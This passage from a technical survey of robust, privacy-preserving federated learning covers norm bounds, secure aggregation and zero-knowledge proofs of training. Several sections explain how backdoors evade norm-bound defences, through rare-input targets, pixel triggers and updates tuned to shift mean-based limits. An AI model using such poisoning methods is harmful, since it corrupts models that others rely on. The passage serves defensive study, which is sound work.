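| $1.5B$ | one in a billion |

An attacker gains most from an update whose length is just below the steep part of this curve. Zhu and colleagues multiply the length of an update by its chance of passing and find a maximum of $1.24B$, compared with $B$ under an exact check. The maximum falls to $1.13B$ with 3,000 vectors and $1.08B$ with 9,000. A server can also compensate for the difference by announcing a slightly smaller $B$.

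### What the guarantee amounts to

*Armadillo* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2025) encrypts updates with a lattice scheme and proves the same $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ bounds on them. Its goal, called disruption resistance, is that malicious clients can affect the sum only by misreporting their own inputs within the permitted range. RoFL and ACORN claimed to keep updates private even from a server that deviates from the protocol, but Ma and colleagues argue that the security arguments behind these claims fail once clients have to prove bounds on their inputs. The usual argument requires choosing some hash outputs after the fact, which conflicts with proofs about values computed from those outputs. *Armadillo* claims privacy only against a server that follows the protocol while trying to learn what it can.

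The permitted range turns into a limit on influence. If $f$ of the $m$ clients in a round are malicious and each update has a length of at most $B$, together they add a vector no longer than

$$\frac{fB}{m}$$

to the average. In the first ten-client example, a limit of 3 forces the attacker to replace −29 by −3, and the average becomes 0.6 instead of −2.0. The model still moves in the honest direction. But the attacker can use its full allowance again in the next round, and an arithmetic limit on length does not show how much of it a backdoor needs.

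### Backdoors under a norm bound

Lycklama and colleagues examined this in the two image tasks from the opening section, in which one client planted a backdoor in a single round. The digit task used Federated-MNIST, with each of 3,383 writers as a client, and the attacker wanted the model to read certain writers' 7s as 1s. The photo task used CIFAR-10, divided unevenly among 100 clients, and the attacker wanted the model to label green cars as birds.

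An $L_2$ bound of 4.0 for digits and 5.0 for photographs stopped this single-round attack by three attackers that knew the bound and adapted to it. The simplest, projected gradient descent (PGD), trains on the backdoor while repeatedly shrinking its update to stay within the bound. Neurotoxin mainly alters parameters that honest clients rarely change, so that their updates will not overwrite the backdoor. Anticipate simulates several future rounds and optimises its update for the effect that will remain after them.

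In the next experiment, the attacker controlled one client in every round. Without a bound, it kept the backdoor's accuracy above 95% on digits and above 80% on photographs. Bounds of 1.0 for digits and 5.0 for photographs prevented this with hardly any loss of accuracy on the main task. The digit task thus needed a tighter bound than it did against a single attempt.

The bound gave less protection as the attacker controlled more clients. With two malicious clients among the 30 in each round, the digit backdoor had almost no success, but with eight its accuracy exceeded 50%. In the photo task, the backdoor failed with two malicious clients out of 40 but succeeded with 20. When attackers controlled this many clients, scaling up their updates mattered less, and clients that trained on mislabelled images reached at least 60% of the backdoor accuracy of clients that wrote their own updates. The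 bound therefore removes much of the advantage of model poisoning over data poisoning, but it cannot stop a large group of attackers.

Untargeted attacks were easier to contain than backdoors. Under tight bounds, the strongest untargeted attack that Lycklama and colleagues tried lowered accuracy by less than 6% over 500 rounds. It began to do serious damage only when the bound was 30 times the median length of the clients' updates, whereas backdoors already succeeded at 15 times the median.

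### Rare inputs

Norm bounds failed against backdoors on unusual inputs. Image and text datasets typically contain a few common kinds of example and a long tail of rare ones. Lycklama and colleagues chose backdoor targets from this tail: 7s written in the European style with a horizontal bar, and Southwest Airlines aeroplanes, which the attacker wanted the model to label as trucks. Under a bound of 1.5 times the median length, a client that took part in every round raised these backdoors' accuracy to 50% after 75 rounds on digits and 500 on photographs, whereas backdoors on ordinary 7s and green cars stayed below 10% throughout.

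The difference comes from the honest clients. Many of them have ordinary 7s, so their updates keep correcting a model that misreads those digits. Hardly any have barred 7s, so that error goes uncorrected. When Lycklama and colleagues removed the bound and let the attacker act only once, the backdoor on ordinary 7s almost vanished within a few rounds, but the one on barred 7s persisted for at least 200 rounds. With the bound in place, a single attack failed on both.

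The model learned the attacker's labels almost perfectly in under 100 rounds, even for images of random noise. An attacker can also make a common input rare by adding an artificial pattern of pixels. This raised the accuracy of the previously unsuccessful backdoors by more than 85% on digits and 25% on photographs.

A bound tight enough to suppress a malicious client's small updates would also suppress honest updates that teach the model rare cases, which it must memorise to handle correctly. For example, the server cannot easily distinguish a client that teaches the model the wrong label for barred 7s from one that teaches the right label, because both send small updates that no other client supports. The attacker can even follow the training procedure, since training honestly on mislabelled rare images was at least half as effective as model poisoning.

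Lycklama and colleagues still consider norm bounds valuable, because a persistent attack requires the server to select malicious clients repeatedly. They estimate that an attacker in a large deployment would have to control more than 1% of all clients, which could mean hundreds of thousands of devices. This argument does not apply to a consortium of twenty hospitals, where a single compromised member could attack in every round if all members always take part.

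### Choosing the bound

The experiments used different bounds for different models, and no single value suits them all. The length of an honest update depends on the architecture, the training settings and the data. It also shrinks as the model converges, so a fixed bound that fits the early rounds lets attackers send updates longer than honest ones in later rounds.

RoFL can instead adjust the bound in every round. The clients report the lengths of their updates, and the server sets the bound to 1.5 times the median, since the median itself would be too low for half the clients. Clients don't have to prove that the lengths they report are correct, because a malicious minority cannot push the median beyond the range of the honest values. This method produced bounds between 0.24 and 0.86 in the digit task and between 1.96 and 2.81 in the photo task. These bounds stopped the backdoors on common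 inputs without slowing training. The reports reveal each client's update length, which Lycklama and colleagues consider a minor loss of privacy. A server with suitable public data could instead train on it and estimate the bound from its own update.

If an honest client's update is longer than the bound, the client clips it by scaling the whole vector down to the bound. A bound that is too tight therefore weakens the client's contribution but does not get the client excluded. Bounds of 0.1 for digits and 1.0 for photographs slowed training of the whole model in this way.

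Clipping can even help an attacker. If an attacker adds −2.9 to the nine scattered values from the opening section (−2, −1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5), the average of all ten is 0.61 without a bound. A bound of 3 reduces the honest 5 to 3 but leaves the −2.9 unchanged, so the average falls to 0.41. In experiments by Xing and colleagues, shrinking honest updates to the bound likewise gave poisoned updates more relative weight and raised the accuracy of the backdoor.

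### Direction as well as length

The attack that sends the honest average multiplied by −0.5 passes any reasonable norm bound, but it points the wrong way. A server could catch it by comparing directions if it had a trustworthy reference vector $v$. The usual measure is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Zhu and colleagues show that their method extends to this test. The server publishes $v$ and a minimum similarity $\alpha$, and the client proves that

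$$\|u\| \le \frac{\langle u, v\rangle}{\alpha\,\|v\|}$$

The right-hand side contains an inner product with a public vector. The server can calculate a commitment to this inner product, and the random vectors test the length on the left. RiseFL can also require an update to lie within distance $B$ of $v$. The client then commits to $u - v$ instead of $u$, and the server adds the missing multiples of $v$ to the sum.

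No Vandalism, or NoV, the system of Xing and colleagues, checks direction separately in each layer of the network, because poisoned data often changes only a few layers noticeably. The client commits to its parameters as in RoFL and proves an $L_2$ bound. For each layer $l$ it also proves whether

$$\langle \delta_l, M_l\rangle \ge 0$$

where $\delta_l$ is the layer's part of the update and $M_l$ the same layer of the current global model. Since $M_l$ is public, the server can compute the commitment to this inner product by raising each parameter's commitment to the matching entry of $M_l$ and multiplying the results. One range proof then shows that the content is not negative. The server ranks the clients by the number of layers that pass and keeps only a fixed share from the top.

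Xing and colleagues tested NoV with 30 clients, three of them malicious, on non-IID data. The attackers used PGD to plant backdoors on rare inputs, the combination that defeats a norm bound. RoFL's bounds filtered out none of their updates. NoV kept the backdoor's accuracy low without harming the main task, and it still worked well with up to 20% malicious clients.

To get these results, NoV discarded many honest updates. In the photo task, it kept 40% of the updates in each round, or 12 of 30. Only three of the 30 were malicious, so at least 15 of the 18 it dropped came from honest clients. In the handwriting task, it kept half and dropped at least 12 honest updates per round. An attacker can also pass the direction test easily by adding a large enough multiple of $M_l$ to each layer, which makes the inner product positive but uses up part of the permitted length.

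### Conditions on the client's data

The conditions so far involve only the update and public reference vectors. *PoCoFL* (George, Mishra and Abidin, 2026) proposes a framework in which a group of clients can agree on rules that also involve private data. In its basic version, a client commits to its dataset and its update. It proves that the model with its update applied has a loss below an agreed threshold on the committed data, and that the dataset is as large as the client claims, neither of which a norm bound can express. The size check matters because the server weights updates by dataset size.

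Another version, for models that learn a series of tasks, limits how far a client may move parameters that were important for earlier tasks. The client proves that it stayed within this limit relative to the model it committed to when it last took part. In both versions, the update is public and only the data and the older model stay private. A further version encrypts the updates but still enforces a norm bound on them.

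To test the loss rule, George and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 100 clients for 100 rounds. In two of the rounds, 20% of the clients sent a model that answers 0 to every image. The final accuracy was 49.4% with the rule and 33.1% without it. They ran this comparison without generating the proofs, which they measured separately on circuits that take four images as input. They chose the threshold by repeated trials. The attack was crude, and almost any test of quality would reject such a model.

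Backdoors are harder to stop with a loss rule. The proof shows that the update fits the data the client committed to, but George and colleagues point out that it does not show the data are genuine. A client that labels barred 7s as 1s, commits to those labels and trains on them will achieve a low loss and pass. Requiring clients to register their dataset commitments when they join prevents them from swapping data between rounds, but they can still register false labels.

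## How are bad updates removed while the good ones stay secret?

In the secure aggregation example, clients A, B and C sent the masked values 98, 34 and 17. Suppose C fails a norm check and the server wants to leave out its update. The other two values add up to 32 modulo 100 instead of 19, the sum of A's 12 and B's 7, because the masks they share with C no longer cancel. The server could treat C as disconnected and ask the others to reconstruct its masks. But they would use key shares that C handed out, and a Byzantine client may have handed out wrong ones. If only the check on the final sum fails, the server cannot identify which client to leave out.

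In such cases the server has to abort the round. Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues (2022) point out that an attacker can then stop training by sending one malformed update in each round. To prevent this, a protocol must remove malformed updates as well as detect them. Their system, EIFFeL, replaces the cancelling masks with secret sharing.

### Splitting a number into shares

Shamir's secret sharing hides a number in a polynomial. Suppose a client wants to share the number 5 among five others so that any two of them can recover it but one alone learns nothing. It picks a random slope, here 4, and calculates points on the line

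$$p(x) = 5 + 4x \pmod{11}$$

The five recipients get $p(1)$ to $p(5)$, which are 9, 2, 6, 10 and 3. Two points determine a line, so the first two recipients can calculate the slope, $2 - 9 = -7 \equiv 4$, and then the secret, $9 - 4 = 5$. A single point is compatible with every possible secret, because some line connects it to each of them. With a random polynomial of degree $m$ instead of a line, any $m + 1$ recipients can recover the secret, but $m$ recipients learn nothing about it.

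Recipients can add secrets without seeing them. If a second client shares the number 3 with the line $3 + 2x$, its shares are 5, 7, 9, 0 and 2. Each recipient adds its two shares, which gives 3, 9, 4, 10 and 5. These lie on the line $8 + 6x$, and a server that collects them learns the sum, 8, but neither secret.

The server can also correct wrong shares. If the third recipient sends 1 instead of 4, the other four points still lie on one line, and any other line passes through at most two of the five. Reed–Solomon decoding, a standard error-correction method, finds the right polynomial efficiently even when there are many shares.

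Error correction does not help if the client that shares the secret hands out points that lie on no line at all. Verifiable secret sharing lets each recipient check its own share. In Feldman's scheme, which EIFFeL uses, the client publishes a power of $g$ for each coefficient of the polynomial. In the toy group from the discussion of Pedersen commitments ($g = 2$, modulo 23), these are $2^5 = 9$ and $2^4 = 16$. The third recipient holds the share 6 and checks that

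$$2^6 = 9 \cdot 16^3 \pmod{23}$$

Both sides equal 18. If the client had sent it a 7, the left side would be 13.

The published value 9 fixes the secret but does not hide it if it is easy to guess, as a rounded model parameter is. Anyone can test guesses against the published value, as with an unsalted hash. EIFFeL shares updates one parameter at a time, so an implementation should blind the published values with a second base $h$, as in a Pedersen commitment.

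### Clients that verify one another

EIFFeL uses a single server and a public bulletin board, a log that everyone can add to and nobody can delete from. The server posts a validity test, such as a norm bound. The test can be any calculation built from additions and multiplications, as long as it checks one update at a time and its parameters are public. Each client then splits its update into shares, one for every client, using polynomials of degree $m$, the largest number of malicious clients the system must withstand. It encrypts each share for its recipient and posts the encrypted shares on the board, along with the values for checking them.

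The client also shares a proof that its update passes the test. Take the update $(3, 4)$ and a limit on its squared length. The calculation contains two multiplications, $3 \cdot 3 = 9$ and $4 \cdot 4 = 16$. The client finds the simplest polynomial that equals the left-hand factors at the points 1 and 2, which is $f(x) = x + 2$, and another for the right-hand factors, here $g(x) = x + 2$ as well. Their product

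$$h(x) = f(x)\,g(x) = x^2 + 4x + 4$$

equals 9 and 16 at the same two points. The client hands out shares of the coefficients of $h$. The other clients can calculate shares of $f$ and $g$ themselves from their shares of the update, and shares of the two products from their shares of $h$.

To pass off $4 \cdot 4$ as 10, a client would have to share a different $h$, which could agree with $f \cdot g$ at no more than two points. Once all shares are on the board, the server announces a random number $r$, and the clients post shares of the test result and of a value that is zero if $f(r)\,g(r) = h(r)$. The server reconstructs both, correcting errors in the process. In general, a false claim about $M$ multiplications has a probability of at most $(2M - 2)/|\mathbb{F}|$ of going undetected, where $|\mathbb{F}|$ is the number of values the arithmetic allows. With the 56-bit numbers that Roy Chowdhury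 and colleagues used, a false claim about 4,000 multiplications would pass at most once in nine trillion attempts.

In the last step, each remaining client adds up its shares of all the valid updates and sends the total to the server, which reconstructs the sum. The clients leave out shares of rejected updates, so those updates do not affect the sum. In an experiment with 100 clients, 10% of them malicious, a digit classifier trained this way reached the same accuracy as one trained without an attack.

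### False accusations

Because clients verify one another, a malicious client can falsely accuse an honest one of sending it a bad share. EIFFeL settles such accusations by counting them. Suppose ten clients take part and at most two are malicious. If three or more clients accuse the same client, at least one accuser is honest, so the server excludes the accused. A client that accuses three or more others must have accused an honest one, so the server excludes the accuser.

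If a client receives only one or two flags, either side could be lying, so the accused client must publish the disputed share. Anyone can then compare it with the check values on the board. If the share is valid, the accuser must use it; otherwise, the server excludes the accused client. An honest client loses no privacy, because only malicious clients accuse it and they already hold the shares it publishes.

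The server could also cheat by excluding a client whose update passed. But the shares from which it reconstructed the result are on the board, so the client can repeat the reconstruction in public. If the client is right, all honest clients abort the round. The sum from any completed round therefore includes every honest client's update. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues do not protect against a server that accepts malformed updates, since it would only be damaging its own model. The server marks a client as malicious if it withholds shares of other clients' results, even if the client is a phone that lost its connection at that moment.

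All of this works only if the number of malicious clients $m$ is below $\lfloor (n-1)/3 \rfloor$, which means at most two in ten or 32 in a hundred. The limit comes from error correction. When the server reconstructs a result about one honest client, the other $n - 1$ clients supply the shares. The correct polynomial passes through the $n - 1 - m$ honest ones. A wrong polynomial of degree $m$ can pass through at most $m$ of those, plus the $m$ shares that malicious clients invent to fit it. The server can be sure of picking the correct one if

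$$n - 1 - m > 2m$$

If more clients than this collude, they may be able to get honest updates rejected. More than $m$ colluding clients could also pool their shares to read everyone's update.

### Distances between hidden updates

Krum compares each update with all the others, so it cannot be run as a test of one update at a time. BREA, a forerunner of ByzSecAgg, solved this with Shamir's secret-sharing scheme. As Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues describe it, clients secret-share their updates with one another and calculate distances between the shares, and the server uses the results to exclude outliers.

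The numbers 5 and 3 from the earlier example show why this works. The differences between their shares are 4, 6, 8, 10 and 1 modulo 11. Each recipient squares its difference, which gives 5, 3, 9, 1 and 1. These values lie on the polynomial

$$(2 + 2x)^2 = 4 + 8x + 4x^2$$

whose value at zero is 4, the squared distance between 5 and 3. Squaring doubles the degree, so the server now needs three correct values instead of two, and more still to correct errors.

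BREA is expensive because every share is as long as the update itself and clients commit to every parameter separately. ByzSecAgg, the system of Jahani-Nezhad and colleagues, cuts each update into $K$ pieces and hides all of them in one polynomial, so that a share is only as long as one piece. Squaring this polynomial would mix up the pieces, so each client also shares a second polynomial with the pieces in reverse order. For $K = 2$, let $a$ and $b$ be the differences between two clients' first and second pieces. Leaving out the random terms, which start at $x^2$, the product of the two polynomials is

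$$(a + bx)(b + ax) = ab + (a^2 + b^2)\,x + ab\,x^2$$

The coefficient of $x$ is the squared distance. The clients hide the other coefficients by adding random polynomials that have no $x$ term. The server then runs Multi-Krum on the distances and publishes the list of selected clients, and everyone adds up those clients' shares.

The second polynomial creates an opportunity to cheat. A client could put a harmless update into it to distort the distances while a harmful one entered the sum. The commitments prevent this. For a piece with entries $w_1, w_2, \dots$, the client publishes

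$$C = g^{\,w_1 + w_2\beta + w_3\beta^2 + \cdots}$$

which is a single group element however long the piece is. Nobody may know $\beta$. A trusted authority picks it once and publishes only the powers $g, g^{\beta}, g^{\beta^2}$ and so on, from which clients calculate their commitments. Recipients check their shares of both polynomials against the same commitments, much as in Feldman's scheme, so both must contain the same pieces. Anyone who learned $\beta$ could construct a different piece with the same commitment.

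Clients can still lie about the distances they calculate, and the server corrects these lies by Reed–Solomon decoding. With $N$ clients, of which $D$ may drop out, $A$ may be Byzantine and $T$ may pool what they see, the number of pieces can be at most

$$K \le \frac{N - D + 1}{2} - A - T$$

If no clients drop out, a group of ten can tolerate two that are both Byzantine and colluding, with each update kept in one piece. A group of 1,000 with 200 dropouts, 100 Byzantine clients and 100 colluding ones can split each update into up to 200 pieces. The server learns more than in EIFFeL because it sees the distance between every pair of updates, which could reveal, for example, which hospitals treat similar patients.

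### Two servers instead of many verifiers

EIFFeL and ByzSecAgg require clients to exchange messages with one another and stay online through several steps. Another approach splits the updates between two servers that do not collude. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues consider this unrealistic because a company such as Meta would need an independent partner willing to do as much computation as it does. A group of hospitals might find such a partner more easily.

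*AlphaFL* (Jiang, Zarezadeh and colleagues, 2025) proposed a protocol that protects updates as long as one of two servers is honest, even if the other colludes with any number of clients. Each client splits every parameter into two random numbers that add up to it and gives one to each server. A message authentication code (MAC) prevents a server from changing its part later. Suppose the secret key is $\alpha = 7$, and one server holds 3 and the other 4. To share the number 12 modulo 100, a client might give the servers 70 and 42. The MAC is $7 \cdot 12 = 84$, which the servers also hold in two parts, say 50 and 34. If the first server adds 5 to its 70, the shared number becomes 17, and the MAC would have to rise by $5 \cdot 7 = 35$. The server knows only its own part of the key, so it would have to guess this amount.

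If the client computed the MAC itself, it would have to know the key $\alpha$ and could reveal it to a colluding server. In the version that withstands such collusion, the client and the servers therefore compute the MAC jointly without revealing the key to one another. Jiang and colleagues showed that a colluding client and server could recover the honest server's part of the key in an input protocol that the software package MP-SPDZ already provided.

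The servers then check that each entry and the length of the whole update are within set limits. They multiply each update by a hidden bit, 1 if it passed the length check and 0 if it failed, before adding it to the sum, so neither server learns which clients it excluded. An honest server can use the MACs to verify that the other server followed the protocol, but outsiders cannot. Any malicious participant can still make the protocol abort, which Jiang and colleagues accept as unavoidable in their setting.

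*PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) also relies on one honest server among two or more, but it supports Krum, the trimmed mean and FLTrust, a rule that compares updates with one the server computes on a small clean dataset. Clients encrypt their updates with a homomorphic scheme, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers, and decryption requires all the servers. Because sorting encrypted numbers is slow, the servers jointly generate a secret random number $r$ in encrypted form. Each client multiplies its parameters by $r$ before sending them, and the servers decrypt only masked results. For the trimmed mean, these are the differences between clients' masked parameters. If $r = 1{,}000$ and two clients hold 12 and 7, the servers decrypt 5,000. They learn which value is larger and can use this to sort the encrypted parameters.

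Each client also publishes $g^u$ for every parameter $u$, where $g = g_0^{\,r}$. If a server reports the masked difference $d$, the others check that

$$\frac{g^{12}}{g^{7}} = g_0^{\,d}$$

which holds only for $d = 5r$. On any mismatch, an honest server withholds its part of the decryption and the round ends. This exposes a cheating server, but a client can trigger the same abort by encrypting one update and committing to another.

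The privacy of PRoVeFL is weaker than Kasyap and colleagues claim. They argue that $g^u$ reveals nothing because discrete logarithms are hard to compute, but anyone can look up a parameter rounded to 16 bits in a list of the 65,536 possible values of $g^u$. Two colluding clients can also find the mask $r$ with a server's help, because they know the difference between their own updates and can divide the masked gap by it. To prevent this, Kasyap and colleagues add a small random number to each masked result. That number must be less than half the smallest masked gap between any two clients to preserve their order, so dividing by a large known difference still gives a good estimate of $r$.

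Kasyap and colleagues state that Krum tolerates $f < n/2$ malicious clients out of $n$, although Krum's own guarantee requires $2f + 2 < n$. In their tests on CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed close to 90% with up to 40% malicious clients.

### Proofs for outsiders

None of these protocols lets an outsider, such as a regulator, verify the result without trusting at least one of the servers or most of the clients. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that does, but its server sees every update in plain form, so the updates stay secret only from the public and the other clients.

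Each client scales its update to a standard length, publishes a Pedersen commitment to every parameter and to the original length, and gives the server the openings. The server adds up the scaled updates and calculates the cosine similarity between each update and this sum. It excludes clients below a public threshold and averages the rest. For each client, it also publishes a commitment to 1 or 0, depending on whether it kept the update, and proves in zero knowledge that

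- it calculated the similarities from the committed updates,
- each hidden 1 or 0 matches the threshold, and
- the new model is the average of the updates marked 1.

The second proof compares squares to avoid square roots. It must also show that the similarity is not negative, because an update that points in exactly the wrong direction has the same squared similarity as a perfectly aligned one. The public does not learn which clients the server excluded or how many. Verifiers require the proofs to cover every signed commitment posted before the deadline, so the server cannot drop a client without being detected.

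The proofs hold even if the server is malicious, except for the check that clients have scaled their updates correctly. In the basic version, only the server does this check, so it could let a colluding client submit a longer update. An optional proof by the clients prevents this. The filter is meant to tolerate up to half of the clients being malicious, although at exactly half no rule can distinguish the honest clients from the malicious ones.

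### A correct filter can still be a bad one

Lesaignoux and colleagues distinguish between proving that the server applied the published filter and showing that the filter limits the damage from malicious clients, which it does only under its own assumptions. In the opening section's example of scattered updates, a filter that excludes the value farthest from the median removes an honest client and keeps the attacker, even if the server proves that it performed every step correctly.

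AlphaFL rejects updates that exceed a length limit. Jiang and colleagues set this limit to the mean length of all updates and leave finding the best choice to later research. Even if every client is honest, those with longer updates than average are excluded. Attackers can also shift the mean. Suppose eight honest updates have length 1, one attacker sends an update of length 29 and another sends one of length 4. The mean is 4.1, so the protocol rejects the first attacker's update but accepts the second's, which is four times as long as an honest one. A limit set to the median, which is 1 here, would reject both.

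ByzSecAgg inherits the assumptions of Multi-Krum, whose convergence proof assumes that honest clients draw their data independently from a common source. With non-IID data, the server may calculate every distance correctly and still select the wrong clients. EIFFeL can enforce a norm bound perfectly, but the backdoor on barred 7s stays within that bound.

Lesaignoux and colleagues chose their filter partly because it is easy to prove. The choice sacrificed little accuracy in their tests on three datasets. Attacks lowered the model's accuracy by an average of 2.7 percentage points with this filter, 2.8 with the median and 4.1 with Krum. The loss was 1.8 points with their earlier filter, which is too complex to prove efficiently. The new filter performed worst against Min-sum, an attack that keeps malicious updates about as close to the honest ones as the honest ones are to each other. On handwritten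 characters, it classified 91% of clients correctly when 10% were malicious and 81% when 40% were. The tests covered mislabelled data and untargeted attacks but no backdoor with a hidden trigger, so they do not show whether the filter would stop one.

Hiding the filter's decisions also hides its mistakes. Lesaignoux and colleagues keep them secret partly so that attackers cannot learn how close they came to the threshold, but honest clients cannot learn this either. In AlphaFL, even the servers do not know which clients they excluded, so the filter could exclude a hospital with unusual patients from the sum in every round without anyone noticing.

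## Can a server verify that a client really trained?

The checks described so far judge an update by its length, its direction, its distance from other updates, or the loss of the model it produces. A stricter rule would require the client to commit to its dataset once, before the first round. In every round, the client would then have to show that it obtained its update by running the agreed training procedure on that dataset, starting from the current global model.

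Let $D$ be the client's dataset and $s$ the random seed that decides the order in which it uses its examples. The client has published commitments to $D$ and to its update $\Delta$, and it must show that their contents satisfy

$$\Delta = \mathrm{Train}(w^t, D, s) - w^t$$

The server knows the global model $w^t$ and the training settings, such as the learning rate and the number of steps. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) uses the term verifiable computation for techniques that let one party prove it processed its data faithfully without revealing it.

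Requiring each update to be the result of training on the client's own data would stop manipulations that pass a norm bound. For example, a client might send the honest average multiplied by −0.5, or choose −2 because it lies within the spread of honest values. No training run on the client's data would produce either update. The client can prove in zero knowledge that its update came from the required training, or someone else can repeat the training for a few randomly chosen rounds.

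### Fixing the data in advance

A Merkle tree with one salted leaf per example commits a client to its dataset but not to its random seed. A client that chooses its own seed can try thousands and keep the one whose batches push the model where it wants. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, point out that a prover can bias a model this way while running every training step correctly. They propose proving that the finished model is close to the optimum for the committed data, regardless of the steps that produced it. This works for convex problems, such as logistic regression, where every local optimum is also a global one. A client in federated learning usually stops after a few steps, often far from the optimum for its own data, so the method cannot be applied directly.

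Other systems don't let the client choose its training batches. In *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov et al., 2021), participants draw a random number together and hash it with each participant's own number to get the seed for that participant's next batch. *OPFL* (Su, Yao et al., 2026) fixes the order of the batches at the start. Each leaf of the client's tree holds the training input for one round, so the client cannot switch to a more convenient batch later.

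If clients commit to their training data early, an attacker cannot tailor that data to later global models. But a phone keyboard collects new text every day, so a commitment from the first round soon becomes outdated. Each time the server accepts a new commitment, the attacker can again tailor its data to the current model.

### A training step as equations

Take a model with a single parameter $w$ that predicts $wx$ for an input $x$ with the correct answer $y$. If the loss is half the squared error, its gradient is $x(wx - y)$. Let $w = 1.3$, $x = 0.7$, $y = 0.5$ and the learning rate be 0.5. Proof systems work with whole numbers, so the client multiplies everything by ten and rounds down after each multiplication:

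$$\begin{aligned}
13 \cdot 7 &= 10\cdot 9 + 1 &&\text{(prediction 9)}\\
9 - 5 &= 4 &&\text{(error)}\\
7 \cdot 4 &= 10 \cdot 2 + 8 &&\text{(gradient 2)}\\
5 \cdot 2 &= 10 \cdot 1 + 0 &&\text{(step 1)}
\end{aligned}$$

The update is −1, which stands for −0.1. Exact arithmetic would give −0.14, and real systems use a much finer scale. The client commits to $x$, $y$, the intermediate results and the remainders, and proves that they satisfy the four equations. It also needs a range proof that each remainder lies between 0 and 9. Otherwise it could write $91 = 10 \cdot 2 + 71$ and falsely claim that the prediction is 2.

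In a network with many layers, the client proves such equations for every layer of the forward pass, which computes the prediction, then for every layer of the backward pass, which computes the gradients, and finally for the parameter update. Most of the computation is matrix multiplication, in which every entry of the result is an inner product of two vectors. Proving each multiplication separately would take far too long, so *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the sumcheck protocol, as many proof systems do.

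Suppose the client claims that the inner product of $(3, 4)$ and $(2, 5)$ is 26. The line $a(x) = 3 + x$ passes through 3 and 4 at the points 0 and 1, and $b(x) = 2 + 3x$ passes through 2 and 5. The client sends their product,

$$p(x) = (3 + x)(2 + 3x) = 3x^2 + 11x + 6$$

The server checks that $p(0) + p(1) = 6 + 20 = 26$. It then picks a random point, say 7, and checks that $p(7) = 230$ equals $a(7)\cdot b(7) = 10 \cdot 23$. A client that claimed 30 would have to send a different polynomial, which could agree with the correct one at no more than two points. For longer vectors, each repetition of this exchange halves their length, so vectors with a million entries take 20 repetitions. At the end the server needs only one value of each extended vector. The client supplies these values using a polynomial commitment, which lets the client prove the value of a committed polynomial at a single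 point.

Functions such as the exponential do not reduce to a few additions and multiplications. For these, the client shows that each of its pairs of input and output appears in a public table of correct pairs. Suppose every pair is encoded as one number, the table contains 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the client used 2, 2 and 3. The client first commits to these values and to how often it used each table entry. The server then picks a random $\beta$ and checks that

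$$\frac{1}{\beta+2} + \frac{1}{\beta+2} + \frac{1}{\beta+3} = \frac{2}{\beta + 2} + \frac{1}{\beta+3}$$

The left side comes from the client's values and the right side from the table. If the client had used 7, the left side would contain $1/(\beta + 7)$, and the two sides would differ for almost every $\beta$. Liao and colleagues use tables with 65,536 entries. To cover larger inputs to the exponential, they split each input into five digits, look up each digit in its own table and multiply the results, since $e^{a+b} = e^a e^b$.

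### Chaining the steps

A client that takes 300 training steps in a round could send 300 proofs, but the server would have to receive and verify them all. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, avoid this with a system called Kaizen. Verifying a proof is itself a calculation, so a client can express it as equations too. Each new proof covers the current step and also shows that the previous proof was valid, so the last proof covers the whole run. That proof is 1.36 megabytes and takes 103 milliseconds to verify, regardless of the number of steps.

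*zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) combines the proofs for different layers and steps into one, instead of proving the steps one after another. Once a client has committed to the model after every step, each step becomes a separate claim about the models before and after it, so the client can prove the steps in any order.

In federated learning, the chain can restart every round because the starting point $w^t$ is public. The dataset commitment stays the same and links the rounds. At the end of the chain, the client proves that the last model minus $w^t$ equals the committed update. Secure aggregation must include exactly this update in its sum, as in RoFL.

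### Which models have proofs?

Researchers have proved ordinary training steps only for small networks. Kaizen's largest example is VGG-11, an image classifier with about 10 million parameters. zkDL reached the same size, and *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) puts zkDL's proving time in the tens of seconds. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) quotes almost 15 minutes per step for Kaizen.

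Liao and colleagues proved training for models of up to 13 billion parameters by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which takes less computation than full training. LoRA freezes a trained language model and trains only small matrices added to it. The client computes updates only for these matrices, but the proof must also cover the frozen parameters because they still take part in the calculation. The measurements cover only one training step on a single example, which took about five to thirteen minutes to prove on a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), including the commitments.

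A federated round contains many such steps, and waiting for the proofs would slow everyone down. In *ZK-HybridFL* (2026), clients therefore send each update immediately with its hash, continue training, and prove the update in the background. The system challenges them only if the proof is still missing or invalid after a grace period, which is two epochs by default. A manipulated update can influence the model during that time.

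Some systems prove less than their names suggest. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-Based Consensus for Blockchain-Secured Federated Learning* (2025) describes a "zero-knowledge proof of training" in which a client commits to its model and proves the model's accuracy on a public test set, but not how it obtained the model. Liang and colleagues also leave out the training steps, which they consider too computationally demanding to prove for large language models. Their prover commits to a finished model, an auditor then chooses test sequences, and the prover proves the model's loss on them. Such proofs can expose a useless model, but a backdoored model would pass unless the test happened to include the attacker's chosen inputs.

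### Recomputing at random

Repeating a calculation costs much less than proving it, and a participant that cannot predict the checks has to expect one at any time. Gorbunov and colleagues use this for volunteers who pool their computers to train a model on public data, without a central server. One step of their protocol works as follows:

1. Each participant computes a gradient on the batch that its public seed selects, cuts the gradient into parts and broadcasts a hash of each part.
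2. The participants combine the gradients with CenteredClip, a rule that limits the pull of distant vectors.
3. They draw a random number together, which selects the validators and the participants they will check.
4. Each validator recomputes one other participant's gradient, instead of computing its own next gradient, and compares the result with the hashes.
5. If a validator reports a mismatch, everyone repeats the calculation. They ban the accused participant if its hashes are wrong and the accuser if they are right.

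For the joint draw, each participant commits to a random number. Once all commitments are public, everyone opens them and adds up the numbers. If at least one participant chose its number honestly, nobody could have predicted or steered the total. The others must remove any participant that refuses to open its commitment.

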